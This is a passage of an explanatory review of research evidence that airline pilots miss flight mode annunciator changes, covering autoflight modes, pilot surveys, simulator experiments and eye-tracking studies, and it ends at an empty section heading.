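# Evidence that pilots miss flight mode annunciator changes

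## What is a flight mode annunciator, and what is a missed mode change?

A flight mode annunciator (FMA) is a row of short text labels, such as SPD, LNAV and ALT, usually along the top of the main screen in front of each airline pilot. The labels name the automatic modes that are controlling the aircraft or waiting to take over. An airliner is under automatic control for most of a normal flight. It changes modes many times, often without the pilots doing anything, and each change alters a few letters on the FMA.

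A missed mode change is a change of this kind that the crew does not take in. A miss may do no harm, but some have contributed to accidents, including the 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, nobody in the cockpit noted that the autothrottle had entered a mode in which it did not control airspeed.

### The autoflight system

The autoflight system has several parts. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, mainly the elevator on the tail, which pitches the nose up and down, and the ailerons on the wings, which roll the aircraft into turns. The autothrottle (autothrust on an Airbus) sets engine power. The flight management computer stores the route and the planned climb and descent, and calculates targets from them. The flight director draws guidance bars on the screen for a pilot flying by hand. The bars use the same modes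 as the autopilot, so the FMA matters even when the autopilot is off.

In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, Hutchins defines a mode as a way to link a target, such as a speed or a path, to pitch, roll or thrust. For example, heading select mode links a compass direction to roll, and vertical speed mode links a rate of climb or descent to pitch.

Airspeed is more complicated because the system can control it in two ways. With the engines at a fixed power, the elevator can hold a speed by raising the nose to slow the aircraft or lowering it to speed the aircraft up. Alternatively, the elevator can hold a height while the engines hold the speed. *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management* (2023), published by Thailand's aviation regulator, CAAT, explains when each method is used. In climbs and descents, thrust usually stays constant or at idle and the elevator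 controls the speed, while in cruise and on approach, the elevator controls the path and thrust controls the speed. A pilot may therefore have to read two labels and combine them to know what is controlling the speed.

Pilots have two main places to enter what they want the aircraft to do. For anything short-term, such as an instruction from air traffic control to turn or climb, they use the mode control panel (Airbus calls it the flight control unit), a strip of knobs, buttons and small number windows. For anything that affects the rest of the flight, they type into the flight management computer and then select a mode that takes its targets from the stored plan. LNAV does this for the lateral route and VNAV for the vertical profile. VNAV has several submodes, and each submode's label can stand for more than one behaviour. Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008)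 said that a typical airliner had about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes by 2004.

### Reading the labels

The panel has its own lights and number windows, but it shows what a pilot has asked for, while the FMA shows what the system is doing about it. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the Federal Aviation Administration's design guidance for these systems, reproduces the US regulation, which states that "selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication".

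The panel and the FMA can differ for several reasons. A pilot may press a button without fully engaging it. The mode may require a condition that the aircraft has not yet met. Or the system may have entered the requested mode and then left it.

On a Boeing display, the FMA has three columns, for the autothrottle, roll and pitch, and a separate field that shows whether the autopilot is on. Active modes, which are controlling the aircraft now, appear in green. Armed modes, which are waiting for a condition, appear in white below them. Suppose an aircraft is turning towards a runway and the crew has armed two modes that follow radio beams, LOC for the runway's centreline and G/S for the descent path. When the aircraft reaches the centreline beam, LOC moves to the top line and turns green, replacing the previous roll mode. G/S does the same in the pitch column when the aircraft meets the descent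 path. If the autothrottle is holding a speed, the top line then reads SPD, LOC, G/S.

Each time a new mode becomes active, the display temporarily draws a green box around its label. The FAA recommends briefly drawing attention to the change this way or by flashing, for example for ten seconds. It also advises manufacturers to reserve sounds for special cases. Most mode changes are therefore silent, and after the box disappears, the label is the only remaining sign of the change.

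Airbus arranges the same information differently. FlyByWire's *Flight Mode Annunciator*, documentation from a project that recreates the Airbus A320 for flight simulators, describes five columns showing thrust, vertical mode, lateral mode, the kind of approach the system can currently fly, and which parts of the system are engaged. Active modes are green here too, but armed ones are cyan, and the box that marks a change is white and stays for ten seconds.

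In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) distinguished three triggers for a mode change. A pilot may act on the controls. The aircraft may reach a target that somebody programmed, perhaps hours earlier. Or the system may change mode to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition, such as flying too fast. The last two are automatic mode changes, which the system makes with no pilot input at that moment.

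One button may activate different modes depending on what the system was doing when the pilot pressed it, so even a pilot's own action can have a result the pilot did not choose. Sarter and Woods pointed out that modes on older equipment changed only in response to the operator. Operators could therefore keep track of the mode by remembering what they had done, but that method no longer works.

### One climb, step by step

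For example, an airliner is flying level at 10,000 feet with its autopilot and autothrottle on, and air traffic control has just cleared it to climb to 14,000. The labels below come from a generic display that NASA's Langley Research Center drew for research and that Rosenkrans reproduced. Abbreviations and details of the logic vary by aircraft type, but the sequence is typical.

At the start, the pitch label reads ALT, for altitude hold. The pilot turns the altitude knob until the window on the panel shows 14,000. The airplane stays at its current altitude because no active mode is using the new target. A pilot who assumed that setting the number had started a climb would wait for the nose to rise.

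Next the pilot presses the flight level change button, which is the only mode selection anyone makes during the manoeuvre. The annunciator changes from ALT to FLC, the autothrottle brings the engines up to climb power, and the elevator controls the airspeed, raising the nose just enough that the extra power makes the aircraft climb rather than speed up. Nobody has set a rate of climb, so the rate depends on the power and airspeed, and it falls as the air gets thinner. A pilot who missed the label and thought that vertical speed mode was active would expect a steady climb of, say, 2,000 feet per minute, and might therefore promise a controller to reach a certain height by a certain point.

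All this time another mode, altitude capture, is armed. It levels the aircraft off smoothly at the altitude set in the window. FAA guidance says that capture should arm automatically, and that if it is always armed, the manufacturer need not display that it is. If the manufacturer omits this display, the FMA does not show in advance that capture will engage next.

As the aircraft nears 14,000 feet, it meets the criteria for altitude capture, and FLC changes to ALTS without any pilot input. (ALTS stands for "altitude select" on the generic display and is used here as the capture label.) The elevator stops controlling speed and instead guides the aircraft along a curve that levels off at 14,000 feet. The autothrottle stops holding climb power and starts controlling speed, so its label changes too.

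A pilot who missed both labels would see the nose come down and hear the engines quieten, as should happen near the top of a climb. The pilot would, however, be mistaken about what the controls will do. The pilot would expect a lower speed setting to raise the nose, but it now reduces power. The pilot would also expect the vertical speed button to work, but one design that the FAA accepts locks out most other vertical modes during capture.

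The altitude knob is the easiest control to misjudge. On an airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, dialing in a lower altitude during capture immediately puts the system into a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft descends without regard to any altitude limits in the stored plan. A pilot could reasonably expect the knob to do nothing until a button is pressed, as was the case at 10,000 feet. Outside capture, a pilot can start an open descent by turning the knob and then pulling it, but during capture turning it is enough. The FAA gives a similar reason for singling out altitude capture as a mode that the FMA should show: although the mode is brief, a pilot's actions may have different effects during it.

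Once the aircraft is level, ALTS changes to ALT. The elevator holds 14,000 feet, the autothrottle continues to hold the speed, and to the pilots nothing seems to have happened. If the aircraft is then cleared to 16,000 feet, a pilot who thinks it is still in FLC would dial in the new altitude and expect it to climb, as it would have done a minute earlier. But it will stay at 14,000 feet until someone selects a climb mode.

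### What the crew should know, and who should be watching

Sarter and Woods defined mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of an automated system. In practice, this means knowing which modes are active and armed and what the aircraft will do as a result. In the climb, for example, the pilot has to read FLC correctly and also know that capture comes next, roughly when, and what it will change.

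Mode confusion is a failure of this knowledge, and the definition Rosenkrans quoted covers two cases. In the first, the crew believes the system is in a different mode from the real one. In the second, the crew knows the mode but does not fully understand how the system behaves in it. The pilot who waits at 14,000 feet thinking FLC is active is an example of the first. A pilot who reads ALTS, knows it means capture, and turns the altitude knob without realising what it will do is an example of the second.

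An automation surprise occurs when the automation makes the aircraft do something the crew did not expect. The term is sometimes used almost interchangeably with "mode confusion", but a crew can be confused for a long time before an event surprises them. If their wrong belief never affects the flight path, there may be no surprise. *Development and Evaluation of an Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, Midkiff and Hansman, 1996) used a third term, "mode awareness problem", for a mismatch between what pilots expect of the system and what it is doing.

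Confusion about the mode can lead the crew to take a wrong action, such as turning the knob during capture, or to do nothing when they ought to step in. Sarter and Woods saw the failure to intervene as a newer danger that grew as systems became able to carry out long sequences unaided. A person who has lost track of a simple machine's mode generally has to do something before trouble starts, but an autoflight system may get into trouble without any action from the crew.

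Two pilots share the work of preventing missed mode changes. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autoflight system. The pilot monitoring checks the flight path and handles other tasks, such as the radio and checklists. The captain and first officer can swap these roles. Older documents call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying".

CAAT wants both pilots to know which modes are armed or engaged, which targets are set, how the aircraft is responding, and when a mode changes. It recommends that the pilot flying follow a routine that some airlines developed. The pilot confirms an entry with the other pilot, activates it, monitors the mode labels on the FMA to check that the system performs as desired, and intervenes if it does not. CAAT also recommends that crews announce changes aloud, whether a pilot or the system made them. These announcements, known as callouts,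 give the second pilot a chance to catch what the first has missed.

### Four ways to miss a change

"The crew missed it" can mean several different things. Suppose that FLC has just changed to ALTS and the pilot monitoring makes no callout.

Perhaps the controller was talking, the next frequency needed dialling in, and no one looked at the FMA while the box was there. Perhaps the pilot looked at the label but was expecting FLC and did not notice the new letters. A pilot can also notice that the label now reads ALTS without understanding that the altitude knob has a different effect. This pilot might well have made the callout correctly. Or the pilot may understand the change, see a colleague reach for the knob, and know what will follow, but say nothing in the belief that the colleague knows it too.

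These failures can look identical from outside, but they call for different remedies. A brighter box might help a pilot who looks but does not notice the change, and could attract the attention of one who is not looking, but it does not help a pilot who reads the label and draws the wrong conclusion. That pilot needs better teaching, a display that explains more, or a system with simpler rules. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, a talk on Boeing's research into mode awareness, divided recommendations along similar lines, with separate headings for training pilots' knowledge of the system, training their monitoring skills, redesigning the interface and redesigning the functions behind it.

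Some of the four are harder to observe than others. An eye tracker, which records where a pilot's gaze rests, helps considerably in distinguishing not looking from the other three. Distinguishing noticing from understanding requires something more, such as questioning the pilot or using a situation in which the two would lead to different actions. Gaze data also need careful interpretation, since a pilot may see the box appear in peripheral vision without looking directly at the label.

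## What did simulator studies show before eye tracking?

The first researchers to study missed mode changes had no recordings of where pilots looked. They asked airline pilots about their experience with automation, then gave pilots simulator tasks chosen to expose what the pilots did not know or had not noticed.

### What pilots reported

In the late 1970s the US Congress was asking whether cockpit automation made flying less safe, and NASA's Ames Research Center began studying the question in 1979. Later work included a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was an early "glass cockpit" airliner, in which computer screens replaced many of the dials. The study, Wiener's (1989) *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, found that the pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload,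 their errors and their ability to manage the flight.

In Wiener's questionnaire, pilots rated 36 statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Two bear directly on modes. The first was that the automation still did things that surprised the pilot, and the second was that there were still modes and features the pilot did not understand. By Sarter and Woods's reading of the results, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed with the first statement and about 20% with the second.

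Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe actual incidents. They sent out 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies. About two thirds of respondents said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods regarded this as a replication of Wiener's results, although 45% is more than double Wiener's figure. Among pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 67% disagreed that there were modes they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours.

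Twenty-eight of the incident reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. The most common involved vertical speed mode. If a pilot selects a climb too steep for the aircraft to hold its speed, and the speed strays too far from its target, the system drops the selected rate and changes to level change mode, the 737's equivalent of FLC in the climb described earlier. The rate of climb may then change sharply without anyone touching a control. More of the reports concerned VNAV (63) and trouble entering data into the flight management computer (54).

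We cannot tell from these counts how often pilots miss a mode change. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to reply. Pilots also cannot report a change that they didn't notice and that had no visible effect.

To check the reports against behaviour, Sarter watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions as they converted to the 737-300. Most learned the basic operations quickly, but late in training they still had many of the difficulties that experienced pilots had reported. These included losing track of automatic mode changes, such as the change to altitude hold after levelling off.

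Pilots' attitudes toward automation improved over the following decade. *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) found that pilots starting 757 training at Continental Airlines felt far more positive about automation than pilots in earlier field studies. But *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward), which repeated part of Wiener's survey at a different airline in 1998, found that the 562 usable replies closely resembled the original ones, even though the typical pilot had more than twice as many hours on the aircraft as in Wiener's survey.

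Hutchins and colleagues also added their own statement, that the pilot always consults the FMA to find out which mode is active. They recognised that pilots might be tempted to give the official answer. Several pilots admitted that they did not always consult the FMA and wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

### Testing twenty pilots on one flight

Sarter and Woods next used the reported problems to design an experiment. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor sat in the other seat and also acted as air traffic control. An observer behind them recorded each pilot's actions on a prepared sheet listing the possible courses of action.

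Some of the tests were events, such as a changed clearance or an equipment failure. Others were questions about what the system would do next or how the pilot would handle a hypothetical problem. These questions were asked when the pilot was not busy.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven less routine tasks. Sarter and Woods attributed the trouble with three of these seven to poor mode awareness.

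One of the three was abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. On this aircraft the autothrottle advances the engines to takeoff power, and the FMA shows N1. At 64 knots the label changes to THR HOLD, and from then on the throttles stay wherever the pilot puts them. Below that speed, if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to stop at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When asked about it directly, three of them realised their mistake, and two others suggested holding the throttles back by hand. The other four pilots answered correctly at once, but one of these believed disconnecting was only standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

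The pilots also had to say which labels they expected to see during the takeoff run. Five named both N1 and THR HOLD, twelve named one of them, and three named neither. This tested anticipation, so it does not show that the other 15 pilots would have missed a label when it appeared.

A failure later in the flight came closer to testing detection. At about 3,000 feet on the final approach, after the aircraft had captured the radio beam that marks the descent path, the experimenters cut the signal. The beam indication and the flight director bars disappeared from the attitude display, the 737-300 screen that also carries the FMA. A warning flag appeared only on a small standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that something was wrong, although Sarter and Woods say they were looking directly at the display. An approach from 3,000 feet normally lasts about four minutes,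 so a delay that long would take up most of the approach. However, nobody timed the pilots. The failure was also unusually hard to notice because indications disappeared and no new ones appeared on the display.

Pilots sometimes entered a new target and then forgot to select a mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, nine times in total, and two of the 14 experienced pilots did it once each. Those who forgot were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. The FMA would still have been showing the old mode, so they had either not checked it or not drawn the right conclusion from it.

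Experience evidently helped with that problem, but experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge, and some did not know it. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots were overconfident because they could get through most flights using a few familiar methods and rarely met situations that would expose the gaps. If they were right, surveys such as Wiener's understate the problem.

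The failure rates do not apply to an ordinary flight, because the experimenters chose events that earlier work suggested pilots would find hard. Asking a pilot about a mode also hints that the mode matters. Sarter and Woods criticized a rival method for this reason. In that method, the experimenter stops the simulator, blanks the displays and quizzes the pilot, which can show what the pilot knows when prompted but not what would have come to mind unprompted. Some of Sarter and Woods's own evidence has the same weakness, although such hints would tend to make pilots look better than they are.

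### A broader idea of mode error

Sarter and Woods brought these results together in *How in the World Did I Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Earlier research on mode errors was mostly about simple devices such as word processors, where the typical error was to give a command that would have been right in another mode. Sarter and Woods argued that this description was too narrow for an airliner, because its modes can change automatically.

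In their account, pilots do not need to watch the FMA continuously, because the aircraft's behaviour changes slowly for much of a flight. They instead have to predict when a change is due and look at the right indication at that time. If so, a pilot can miss a label because they did not know a change was coming and had little reason to look for it. The argument is plausible, but the 737 experiment supports only part of it. The experiment showed that many pilots could not predict the labels, but not how this affected where they looked.

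Most of this evidence came from one type of aircraft, and a different design might produce different failures. Two later studies therefore examined the more heavily automated Airbus A320. Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, examined pilots' experience of operating the aircraft and the ways it surprised them. They described poor mode awareness as a symptom of a mismatch between the capabilities of people and machines. Sarter and Woods (2000), under the same title, followed this with a full-mission simulation, the more expensive kind of study that they had decided against for the 737 experiment. They again rejected the view that poor mode awareness is simply a problem with pilots.

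### The wrong descent mode

In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) ran a more direct test at MIT. They gave pilots a wrong mode and measured how long the pilots took to find it. The error was roughly the one suspected in the 1992 crash of an A320 near Strasbourg.

A pilot flying the A320 can set a steady descent as an angle, in flight path angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode. Both modes use the same knob and window on the panel, and a push-button switches between them. On the original panel, the window showed only two digits in either mode, so "-33" could mean a descent at 3.3 degrees or at 3,300 feet per minute.

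The difference is large. An aircraft moving at 140 knots covers about 14,180 feet over the ground each minute. To descend at 3.3 degrees, it must lose height at that speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle:

14,180 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet per minute

A pilot who sets 33 for a 3.3-degree descent but has the wrong mode selected therefore descends at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate. Johnson and Pritchett used nearly the same values, 3.2 degrees and 3,200 feet per minute.

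The 12 participants were working airline pilots who averaged 9,800 flight hours, but none had flown an A320. Each pilot had a head-up display, a transparent screen that superimposes flight data on the pilot's view of the runway. A second screen, lower and to the right, showed the main flight display and a copy of the A320 panel. The pilots could not operate the panel, so they called out the settings they wanted and an experimenter acting as the other pilot typed them in.

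Johnson and Pritchett misled the pilots about the study's purpose, hoping to keep their attention on the head-up display and the view outside. They said they were testing new equipment for landing in poor visibility and wanted to know when each pilot saw the runway and took over by hand. The pilots expected five approaches. On the fourth, the pilot asked for a flight path angle as usual, but the experimenter selected vertical speed.

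The displays showed the error. The label at the top of the main flight display, where the FMA normally sits, read V/S instead of FPA. The panel also indicated vertical speed, next to the same two digits the pilot had asked for. Johnson and Pritchett mention no box or flash to draw attention to the label. The head-up display gave the descent rate as a number, and its symbols showed the nose dropping and the path steepening.

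One pilot noticed the steep nose-down attitude immediately and asked for the mode to be corrected. A second took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six more took over only after losing about 2,800 feet, when they were some 500 feet above the ground and probably too low to recover. The remaining four took no action before the simulated aircraft hit the ground. (The paper's own summary counts seven late recoveries instead of six, which would make 13 pilots.)

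Johnson and Pritchett's abstract reports that 10 of the 12 pilots were "unable to detect the high descent rate" before a significant deviation, but the detailed results show that all 12 commented on the descent rate during the run. Most failed to identify its cause or act in time. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle. Asking for a shallower angle would have helped little, since changing 3.2 to 3.0 in vertical speed mode only reduces the descent from 3,200 to 3,000 feet per minute. One pilot worried about the descent, then attributed it to the flight path angle mode he believed was active.

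A descent of 2,800 feet at the full rate takes more than 50 seconds, so the six late pilots had time to read a label. Yet only one of the 12 identified the wrong mode before the run ended, and that pilot's first clue was the aircraft's attitude. Only two pilots noticed the mode labels, both after they had acted. The others judged the approach by the aircraft's behaviour, using rules of thumb such as a maximum descent rate near the ground. With these rules, they could detect a problem but not identify it.

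The exact proportion of 10 in 12 means little outside this experiment, which differed from airline flying in several ways. The pilots were new to the head-up display, the panel and flight path angle mode, and Johnson and Pritchett thought that trained crews would probably be quicker. They also expected two real pilots to do better than one pilot with an unhelpful experimenter. The simulator gave no spoken ground-proximity warning, which matched the accident aircraft but not most airliners today, and the briefing encouraged pilots to look away from the labels. Still, it seems informative that a correct label, displayed for most of a minute, helped almost none of the pilots find the cause, even though they already knew something was wrong.

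The experiment also tested a mistaken selection rather than an automatic change. None of the pilots checked which mode the experimenter had selected, even though they had asked for a mode and knew which label to look for. Knowing the label should have made the error easier to catch than an unexpected change.

### Had they looked?

Johnson and Pritchett used the pilots' comments during the run and their answers to questions afterwards to learn what each pilot had noticed. Neither source shows whether a pilot never looked down at V/S or looked and mistook it for FPA. Both explanations fit the pilots' complaints that the labels were too low in their field of view and that the labels for different modes looked too similar.

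Sarter and Woods had the same difficulty. Their observer could see that a pilot was facing the attitude display, but not whether the pilot was looking at the mode annunciator at its edge. Asking pilots during the flight would not have helped, because the question would have prompted them to look. A later simulator study of Boeing 747-400 pilots used an eye tracker to record where they looked.

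## What did eye tracking show about pilots' attention to mode annunciations?

Boeing, NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Illinois conducted the 747-400 study jointly. Sarter, who had run the 737 experiment with Woods, worked on it with Mumaw, then at Boeing, and Wickens, who models how people divide their attention among displays. The team produced a project report in 2000, and Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the main account in 2007. They investigated whether pilots lose track of the automation because they scan the displays badly or because they do not know what to expect from the system, a question earlier studies had left open.

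### An ordinary flight with planned difficulties

The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400. Mumaw said in the 2000 talk that each pilot flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that reproduced the cockpit but did not move. An experimenter in the second seat acted as pilot monitoring, and air traffic control instructions came from another location. The pilots used real airline checklists, procedures and flight papers.

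An eye tracker recorded each fixation, a pause of the eye on one spot. The team divided the displays into areas to add up the time a pilot spent looking at each one. The autothrottle, roll and pitch columns of the FMA were each a separate area.

Most of the planned events also happen on real flights. Before takeoff the runway changed, which deleted the takeoff speeds from the flight management computer. Later a controller directed the aircraft off its stored route and profile, and the pilot then had to return to LNAV and VNAV. The flight also included a new cruise altitude, a speed reduction, and a loss of the descent-path signal on final approach, much like the one in the 737 experiment. The experimenters also changed a label on the FMA three times without changing the underlying mode.

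A test of each pilot's knowledge of the system came after the flight, so its questions could not hint at what mattered.

### How long pilots looked at the labels

In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review written for the FAA, Sarter (2024) reports that, averaged over the flight, the pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the primary flight display and 25% looking at the navigation display, which shows the route on a map. They looked outside only 3% of the time until the final approach. Within the primary flight display, they mostly looked at airspeed, attitude, altitude and vertical speed. They spent 2.5% of their time looking at the FMA, and a typical glance at it lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen.

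Over an hour, 2.5% of the time is 90 seconds, or about 225 glances at the FMA lasting 0.40 seconds each. That averages one glance every 16 seconds, so the pilots did not ignore the FMA, although some gaps between glances may have been long.

Pilots may spend little time looking at mode annunciations without neglecting them. Airspeed and altitude can change continuously, while a mode label may stay the same for many minutes and takes only a moment to read. It matters more whether pilots look soon after a label changes and what they understand from it.

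Pilots in an earlier study probably spent almost the same share of their time looking at the FMA. Huettig and colleagues (1999) tracked the eyes of the pilot flying in an Airbus A340 simulator, first with three crews on a flight between two European airports and then with one crew on six approaches. Sarter reports that these pilots looked at the FMA 4.7% of the time, nearly twice the figure for the 747-400, but the difference probably comes from how the percentages were calculated. The pilots spent about 40% of their time on the primary flight display, and Sarter's percentages for the instruments on it (about 30% for altitude, for example) appear to be shares of that 40%. If the FMA figure is too, it amounts to 1.9% of all viewing time.

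A comparison in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) supports this reading, since it puts one of Huettig's pilots at 2%. The table below gives its figures for the percentage of time the pilot flying spent looking at each indication during approaches with the autopilot on.

| Aircraft simulated | Pilots tracked | Attitude | Airspeed | Altitude | FMA |
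|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747-400 | 17 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Airbus A330 (Huettig) | 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Airbus A330 (a later study) | 8 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Airbus A320 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Boeing 777 and Airbus A330 | 8 | 31 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

The samples are small, and Mumaw and colleagues note that individual pilots in such studies sometimes differ by a factor of two or more. Still, the FMA's share is low in every row, and the rows cover aircraft from two manufacturers.

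Pilots can spend much more time looking at the flight mode annunciator (FMA) when they have a reason to consult it. When A320 crews abandoned a landing and climbed away, both the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring spent 16% of their time looking at the FMA. This manoeuvre brings several mode changes in quick succession, and the crew knows when it begins.

Diez and colleagues (2001) had five Boeing 777 pilots fly a desktop simulator of the 747-400 and interrupted each flight to ask what the instruments had been showing. Sarter reports that the pilots remembered altitude, airspeed, engine power and position well but did much worse on the autothrottle and pitch labels. They could say whether some mode was engaged but not which one, and they had particular trouble with the submodes of VNAV. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they recalled correctly.

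This result comes from only five pilots, so it is weak evidence that the usual glance is too short. The interruptions also resemble the stop-and-quiz method that Sarter and Woods criticized, and a pilot can read a label correctly, use it and then forget it. But if the glances had been long enough to keep the pilots up to date, they would probably have remembered more than the fact that a mode was on.

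### Changes that pilots did not look at

The 747-400 team also checked whether pilots looked at a label after it changed. They used two time limits, 10 seconds, which is how long the green box stays on the display, and 20 seconds. Mumaw and colleagues give the proportions of changes that got no look within 20 seconds:

- 34% of the changes that the pilot made
- 31% of the changes that the system made and the pilot probably expected
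- 40% of the changes that the system made and the pilot was less likely to expect

Pilots failed to check a third of their own selections, perhaps because they had just pressed a button and thought they knew the result. The difference between expected and less expected changes fits Sarter and Woods's argument that pilots look at the FMA when they think a change is due, but it is only nine percentage points and comes from a small group of pilots.

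In a passage that Rosenkrans quoted from their 2004 conference paper on a new autoflight interface, Boorman and Mumaw of Boeing write that the green box highlights changes but that 30–40 percent of them "go undetected". They credit this to "Boeing research" without naming a study. They probably meant the 747-400 study, though the evidence is circumstantial. Boeing took part in that study, Mumaw worked on both the study and the paper, and the study's rates of 31%, 34% and 40% fit the range.

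If the figure does come from this study, "undetected" is too strong a word for what was measured. The eye tracker showed that a pilot had not looked directly at the label within 20 seconds. Some of these pilots may have looked later or noticed the green box in their peripheral vision. A pilot who looked in time was counted as detecting the change but may not have registered the new mode. The true proportion of undetected changes could therefore be lower or higher than 30–40%.

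Björklund and colleagues (2006) provide some support for the underlying measurement. They tracked the eyes of both pilots in six 737 crews and found that 40% of mode changes got no look within 20 seconds.

It is harder to say whether the green box attracted the 747-400 pilots' eyes. Suppose a pilot glanced at the FMA at random moments, once every 16 seconds on average, and paid no attention to when it changed. The chance of no glance at all in a given 20 seconds would be:

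e^(−20/16) ≈ 0.29

This calculation, which treats the FMA as a single target, gives a figure close to the measured 31–40%, as if the changes had hardly affected where the pilots looked. But if a look had to land on the column that had changed, and glances fell evenly on all three columns, random glances would miss about 66% of changes, far more than the pilots missed.

Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, a later study from NASA's Langley Research Center, covered more than 230 simulated approaches to Memphis. Ten airline crews flew them in 2013 in a cockpit resembling the Boeing 787's. In the five seconds before and the five seconds after a mode change, the pilots looked at the FMA slightly less than they did over the flight as a whole.

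Half of each period came before the change, when there was nothing new to see, so averaging could have hidden a modest increase in attention afterwards. A large increase should still have shown up. Dill and Young concluded that pilots could easily miss a change and that more noticeable signals might be necessary. They saw no significant effect on the safety of these flights.

The crews in this study looked at the FMA far more than the 747-400 pilots had. At least one pilot was looking at it for about 12% of the flight. The pilot flying went an average of 9.5 seconds between looks, and the pilot monitoring went 4.1 seconds. At these rates, few changes would go 20 seconds before either pilot looked at the FMA.

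Several things could explain the gap. The 12% covers two pilots, and the flights were approaches in bad weather and heavy traffic, with no long cruise. The equipment and the way of counting looks also differed. Dill and Young report an average look of less than two seconds, but the average for the pilot monitoring must have been much shorter. Even one-second looks separated by 4.1 seconds would have taken up about a fifth of that pilot's time, well above the 12% for both pilots together.

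Dill and Young pointed out that a pilot who checks the labels regularly still has to remember the previous one to detect a change, so frequent looks do not guarantee that the pilot will notice it.

### Three false labels

The 747-400 team put three false labels on the display to find out what pilots did with the labels they looked at. The first replaced the pitch label during the climb, the second replaced it again after the aircraft had settled on its descent path, and the third replaced the autothrottle label later in the descent. Each named a mode that did not belong in that phase of flight and stayed up for several minutes while the aircraft kept flying in its real mode.

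Mumaw and colleagues reported that 11 of the 20 pilots looked at the first false label and 10 looked at each of the other two. (Sarter's review gives a range of 10 to 12.) Pilots therefore looked at a false label in 31 cases, but called out the error in only one, early in the descent.

One in 31 is a very low rate, but it has several possible explanations. The pilots may have looked at the label without taking in the letters, or read it without knowing that the mode was out of place. Mumaw and colleagues consider both possibilities. Some pilots could also conceivably have noticed something odd, seen that the aircraft was flying normally, and assumed the label was a quirk of the simulator.

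The main difficulty with this test is that its mode changes had no effect on the aircraft, whereas a real change usually affects what the aircraft does, at once or later. A pilot who checked the altitude, speed and flight path would have found them all in order, and trusting several instruments over one strange label is not unreasonable. The result is therefore good evidence that pilots do not routinely check whether the label makes sense, but a poor guide to how often they would miss a real change that mattered.

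### The descent that did not start

The new cruise altitude provided a better test, because the mode, its label and its consequences were all real.

To follow its stored profile, the aircraft has to leave its cruise altitude at a point called the top of descent. With VNAV on, it can do this automatically, but only in the submode VNAV PTH ("path"). When the pilots entered the new cruise altitude, the system switched to another submode, VNAV ALT, which holds an altitude and does not begin the descent. To get the automatic descent, a pilot had to take an extra step to restore VNAV PTH.

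The pilot did not have to take that step right away. In cruise the aircraft flies level in either submode, so its behaviour gave no warning, and VNAV was still on. The pilot had to notice that the second part of the label read ALT instead of PTH and know what this would mean some minutes later.

Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had VNAV PTH before the top of descent. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label during the cruise but did nothing about it. The remaining seven either never looked at it or had gaps in their eye-tracking data for this part of the flight.

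So at least nine of the 16 failures happened even though the pilot had looked at the correct information. Making the label bright enough to attract a glance would not have been enough to prevent them.

Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, add that many of the pilots whose aircraft did not descend were surprised and could not explain why. Their surprise makes it unlikely that they had understood the label and planned to deal with it later. They may have seen "VNAV" and missed the submode, or they may have read the whole label without knowing how VNAV ALT behaves. After the flight, the team asked about each VNAV submode to find out whether the pilot knew enough to act on the label.

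As in the 737 experiment, the team deliberately chose a difficult event, so 16 in 20 is not a failure rate for airline flying. The experimenter in the other seat was there to run the study, while a colleague on a real flight might have spoken up. The problem also becomes fairly obvious when the aircraft stays level past the top of descent, and the crew can then start down in another way. However, this event is better evidence of where the failure lies than the dwell times or the false labels, because it connects what each pilot looked at with what the pilot did.

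### A failure close to the ground

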